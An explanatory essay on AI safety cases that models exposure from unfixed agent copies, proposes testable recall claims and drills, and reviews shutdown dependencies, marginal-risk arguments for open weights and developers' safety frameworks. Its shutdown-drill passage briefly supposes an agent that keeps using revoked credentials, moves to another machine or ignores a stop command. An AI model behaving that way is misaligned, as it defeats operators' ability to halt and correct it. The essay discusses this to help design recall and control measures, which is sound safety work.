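Suppose N₀ faulty copies are running when a fix becomes available. A share f of them never receive it. The others receive it gradually, and the number still waiting halves after each half-life of h days. With λ = ln 2 / h, the number of unfixed copies after t days is

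N(t) = N₀[f + (1 − f)e^(−λt)]

Adding these up over T days gives the total exposure:

E = N₀[fT + (1 − f)(1 − e^(−λT))/λ]

The term fT comes from copies that never receive the fix, and it grows as long as they run. The other term levels off as the remaining copies receive the fix.

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. Each example starts with 100,000 copies.

| Hypothetical deployment | Half-life | Share never fixed | Copy-days in 90 days | Copy-days in a year |
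|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | 1 day | 0% | 0.14 million | 0.14 million |
| Enterprise agent | 14 days | 2% | 2.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Locally run agent | 30 days | 30% | 5.4 million | 14.0 million |
| Agent that nobody fixes | None | 100% | 9.0 million | 36.5 million |

For the locally run agent, copies that never receive the fix account for half of the exposure in the first 90 days and almost four-fifths after a year. Persuading some of their owners to update would therefore help more in the long run than getting everyone else to update a few days sooner.

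The formula counts exposure from when the fix is available, so it leaves out the time needed to notice the fault and write the fix. If that takes d days, the exposure rises by N₀d. Anthropic took roughly three weeks to begin investigating its misrouting fault in 2025. A delay of 21 days would add 2.1 million copy-days to every row of the table. Over 90 days, the exposure of the agent that nobody fixes would then fall from about 62 times the hosted assistant's to about five times, so a hosted provider that is slow to notice faults loses much of the advantage of repairing them quickly.

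### What copy-days leave out

Copies differ in how much harm they can do. If 1% of copies can make payments, and each of those can do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary copy, that 1% accounts for about 91% of the possible harm. A developer could give such copies more weight in the calculation and contact their owners first.

Attackers also look for copies that lack the fix, so the danger to each remaining copy may grow as their number falls. Suppose criminals can attack only 5,000 copies a month. Reducing unfixed copies from 50,000 to 10,000 might then prevent no attacks that month, although it would greatly reduce the number of copy-days.

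The formula includes only the benefits of fast central updates, but a central update can also introduce a fault everywhere. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A safety case that counts rapid repair as a benefit should also estimate the risk of bad updates. If each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure, a provider that made 200 updates a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one serious failure that year.

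A single severe event may also happen before anyone can respond. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. One copy of an agent running for 45 minutes adds only 0.03 copy-days. If an agent could do comparable damage, its developer needs protection in place before the first mistake, such as a fixed spending limit or good evidence that the agent lacks the dangerous ability. Copy-days are more useful for harms that accumulate, such as a slow leak of passwords.

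### Turning recall capability into testable claims

A reviewer can't check a claim as vague as "We can recall the agent." A vendor could instead claim that it can disable at least 95% of running copies within 48 hours of deciding to. The vendor would then need to support several more specific claims and say which events would make each one false.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Events that void the claim |
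|---|---|---|
| The vendor knows where at least 99% of copies run | A register of copies, checked against customers' own records | Someone leaks the weights or installs unregistered copies |
| It can fix or stop 95% of copies | A drill on working copies, with an outsider counting the results | Customers pin an old version; the developer surrenders an upgrade key |
| The fix takes effect within 48 hours | Timed drills, including at night and on holidays | A partner adds an approval step or falls behind on updates |
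| Users cannot refuse an urgent stop | Tests with customers' actual settings and contracts | A new setting or contract lets them refuse |
| The fix removes the whole fault | Repeated attacks, and searches of memory, credentials and running tasks | An attacker finds a new variant, or staff restore a contaminated backup |

A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they seem. If a vendor runs n independent drills and all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 26% after ten drills and falls below 5% only after 59. Few companies would interrupt their customers 59 times, but they could drill often on test copies and occasionally on working agents.

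Routine updates provide evidence without extra disruption. Suppose a vendor finds that 65% of copies still lack an update after 30 days, 47.5% after 60 days and 38.75% after 90 days. The drop halves from 17.5 percentage points in the second 30 days to 8.75 points in the third. If it keeps halving every 30 days, the share will level off at 30%.

The vendor could not work this out from the first month alone. Having 65% of copies still unpatched after 30 days would also fit a half-life of 48 days in which every copy eventually receives the update. Over a year, 100,000 copies would then accumulate 6.9 million unpatched copy-days, compared with 14 million if 30% never receive the update. The calculation also requires a reliable count of copies, which OpenClaw's developers, for example, do not have.

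The response to a voided claim depends on what voided it. If one customer pins an old version, the vendor can exclude that customer from the claim and agree on a separate deadline. If someone leaks the weights, the vendor can never restore its original reach and has to reconsider any argument that depends on its safeguards.

Repairs can themselves undermine a safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company may change without notice. The application's vendor then cannot assume that the system is still the one it tested. The vendor should therefore agree with its model supplier on how it will be notified of changes, and rerun its most important tests after each one.

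### Dependencies that prevent a rollback

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One of the hazards they identified is an architecture whose dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. They derived three constraints from it:

1. The company must not create such a dependency at any point during operation.
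2. If a dependency appears anyway, the company must detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the agent continues any work that affects safety.
3. If the dependency has already led to losses, the company must stop or isolate the agent another way, such as by shutting down its servers, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials. It must remove the dependency before using the agent again.

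The Pentagon depended on Claude in this way. To meet the second constraint, a customer with a tested replacement model would also have to limit the agent's work whenever that model was unavailable.

A company may also have a working off switch but use it too late. Carlucci and colleagues describe cases where staff recognise a problem but wait for approval, or where a warning takes too long to reach them. Public documents they used mention a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged session. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 3,600 in that time. Unless the company can respond faster, it has to slow the agent down or hold its risky actions until someone has checked them.

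Some failures would appear only in a realistic drill. An agent might keep using a stored credential after staff have changed its permissions, or it might move to another machine, and the stop command would then go to the wrong place. Some shutdown methods require the program to cooperate, so a drill should include an agent that does not respond, and testers should check whether its old credentials still work.

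The published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied name someone who can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use before a full audit, but no one who can restrict it. Companies may have given someone that power without disclosing it, but a safety case should name the person who can order a recall and a deputy for when that person is away.

Replacing a model can also create a new hazard. If the company's monitoring tools were adjusted to the old model, they may miss problems in the new one from the day it goes live. An emergency replacement plan should therefore include monitoring that staff have already tested with the substitute.

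Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they cannot say how often these failures occur or whether any particular company is at risk. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that the list may be incomplete. A company can best use their constraints as a list of questions to answer from its own records.

### Stricter thresholds for weaker recall

If two agents have equally harmful faults, the one that its developer cannot repair will usually do more damage. Regulators and companies could therefore set stricter release thresholds for architectures with weak recall. Over 90 days, a model that nobody fixes would have to cause about 1/62 as much harm per copy-day as the hosted assistant in the table for the two to have the same expected harm. This ratio is unsuitable as a legal standard because it depends on invented figures and ignores sudden catastrophes,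 but weaker recall still justifies a stricter threshold.

Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for published models than for hosted ones. They would take into account how well a society can withstand misuse, for example through better cybersecurity. The same model could then cross the threshold one year but not in a later year, when defences have improved.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying each level of open release to concrete, testable safety criteria and postponing release if a model cannot meet them. Postponement hurts people who would benefit from running the model themselves, but the developer can still publish the weights later.

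### The marginal-risk reply

Many developers argue that withholding a model achieves little if similar ones are already public. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the extra harm it makes possible. OpenAI could have made this argument for gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biology knowledge. Recalling a model would not stop attackers who can already download an equally useful one.

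This argument is good when the models are equivalent, but developers need evidence that they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists the minimum a release committee should examine, including which substitutes each type of attacker can use, how the new model performs after malicious fine-tuning, and which people it would newly enable. An older model may be adequate for a government laboratory with its own engineers but not for a novice who needs something easy to use.

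A safety case that relies on a new model's marginal risk should also compare it with models that are equally hard to recall. Suppose a new open-weight model is only as capable as the best hosted assistants, whose providers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the models. The open-weight model would be the first at that level that nobody could withdraw, so its marginal risk could be large even though it offered no new ability.

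Tse and colleagues partly overlook this when they base the strictness of their checks on how a model compares with the closed-source frontier. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed that frontier, and standard evaluations for those that equal it. It would be safer to give the stricter treatment to any model that is clearly more capable than the best one already available to download.

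Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers each publish a model that raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before, the total risk rises by 63%, though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed reference, as Lonkar proposes for an agent's updates.

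Marginal risk is mainly relevant to deliberate misuse, and much less to accidents. If a new agent deletes its users' files, the existence of other capable agents does not make up for the loss, unless those users would otherwise have chosen an agent with a similar fault. A developer that relies on marginal risk to justify publishing a powerful model needs a separate argument that the model is reliable enough for the people who will use it.

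### How developers' frameworks treat release

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe AI risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company's policy covers all its advanced models, while a safety case concerns one system, and some companies now connect the two. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would develop a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level for misuse. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on deployment (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

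Several frameworks take marginal risk into account. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. That rule dates from 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version. A framework template from METR (2025) waives the duty to protect unreleased weights if a more capable open-weight model is already on the market.

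Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective 8 July 2026, places conditions on arguments from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from other companies' models. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

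The policy treats loss of control over the weights mainly as theft. It recommends that developers of models with certain dangerous capabilities present a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The same standard would suit a deliberate open release, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards in either case.

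The framework by Tse and colleagues covers open release. If a model's risk is tolerable but too high for full publication, the developer can offer hosted access or let approved researchers use the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer must suspend the release of a model that crosses a "red line". If the developer discovers this only after publication, the framework relies on others to limit the harm, such as hosting sites that remove copies and organisations that strengthen their defences.

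A company could combine this approach with Anthropic's approval rule. Before any release it could not reverse, its board would have to approve a written estimate of the absolute risk, a comparison with models people can already download, and a plan in case the estimate proved wrong.
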